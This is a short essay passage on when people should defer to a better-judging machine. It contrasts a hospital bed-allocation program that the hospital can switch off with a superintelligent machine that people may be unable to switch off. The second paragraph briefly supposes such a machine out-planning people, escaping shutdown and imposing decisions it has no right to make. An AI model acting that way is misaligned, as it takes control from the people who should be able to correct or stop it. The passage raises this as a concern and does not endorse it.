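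Refusing to follow a better judge can do harm, and the harm may fall on other people. If a program were much better than a hospital's doctors at deciding who needed a bed most urgently, ignoring it would let some patients die unnecessarily. The hospital should probably use the program. But the program's authority would come from the hospital, which could stop using it if the program's decisions got worse or patients had good reason to object. People might still refuse to delegate some decisions to a machine even if it made fewer mistakes, as many do with decisions to kill.

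A superintelligent machine might also impose decisions it has no right to make. Chalmers expects that what happens in a world with such machines may largely depend on what they value. A hospital can switch off a program that allocates beds, but people may be unable to switch off a machine that can out-plan all of them.
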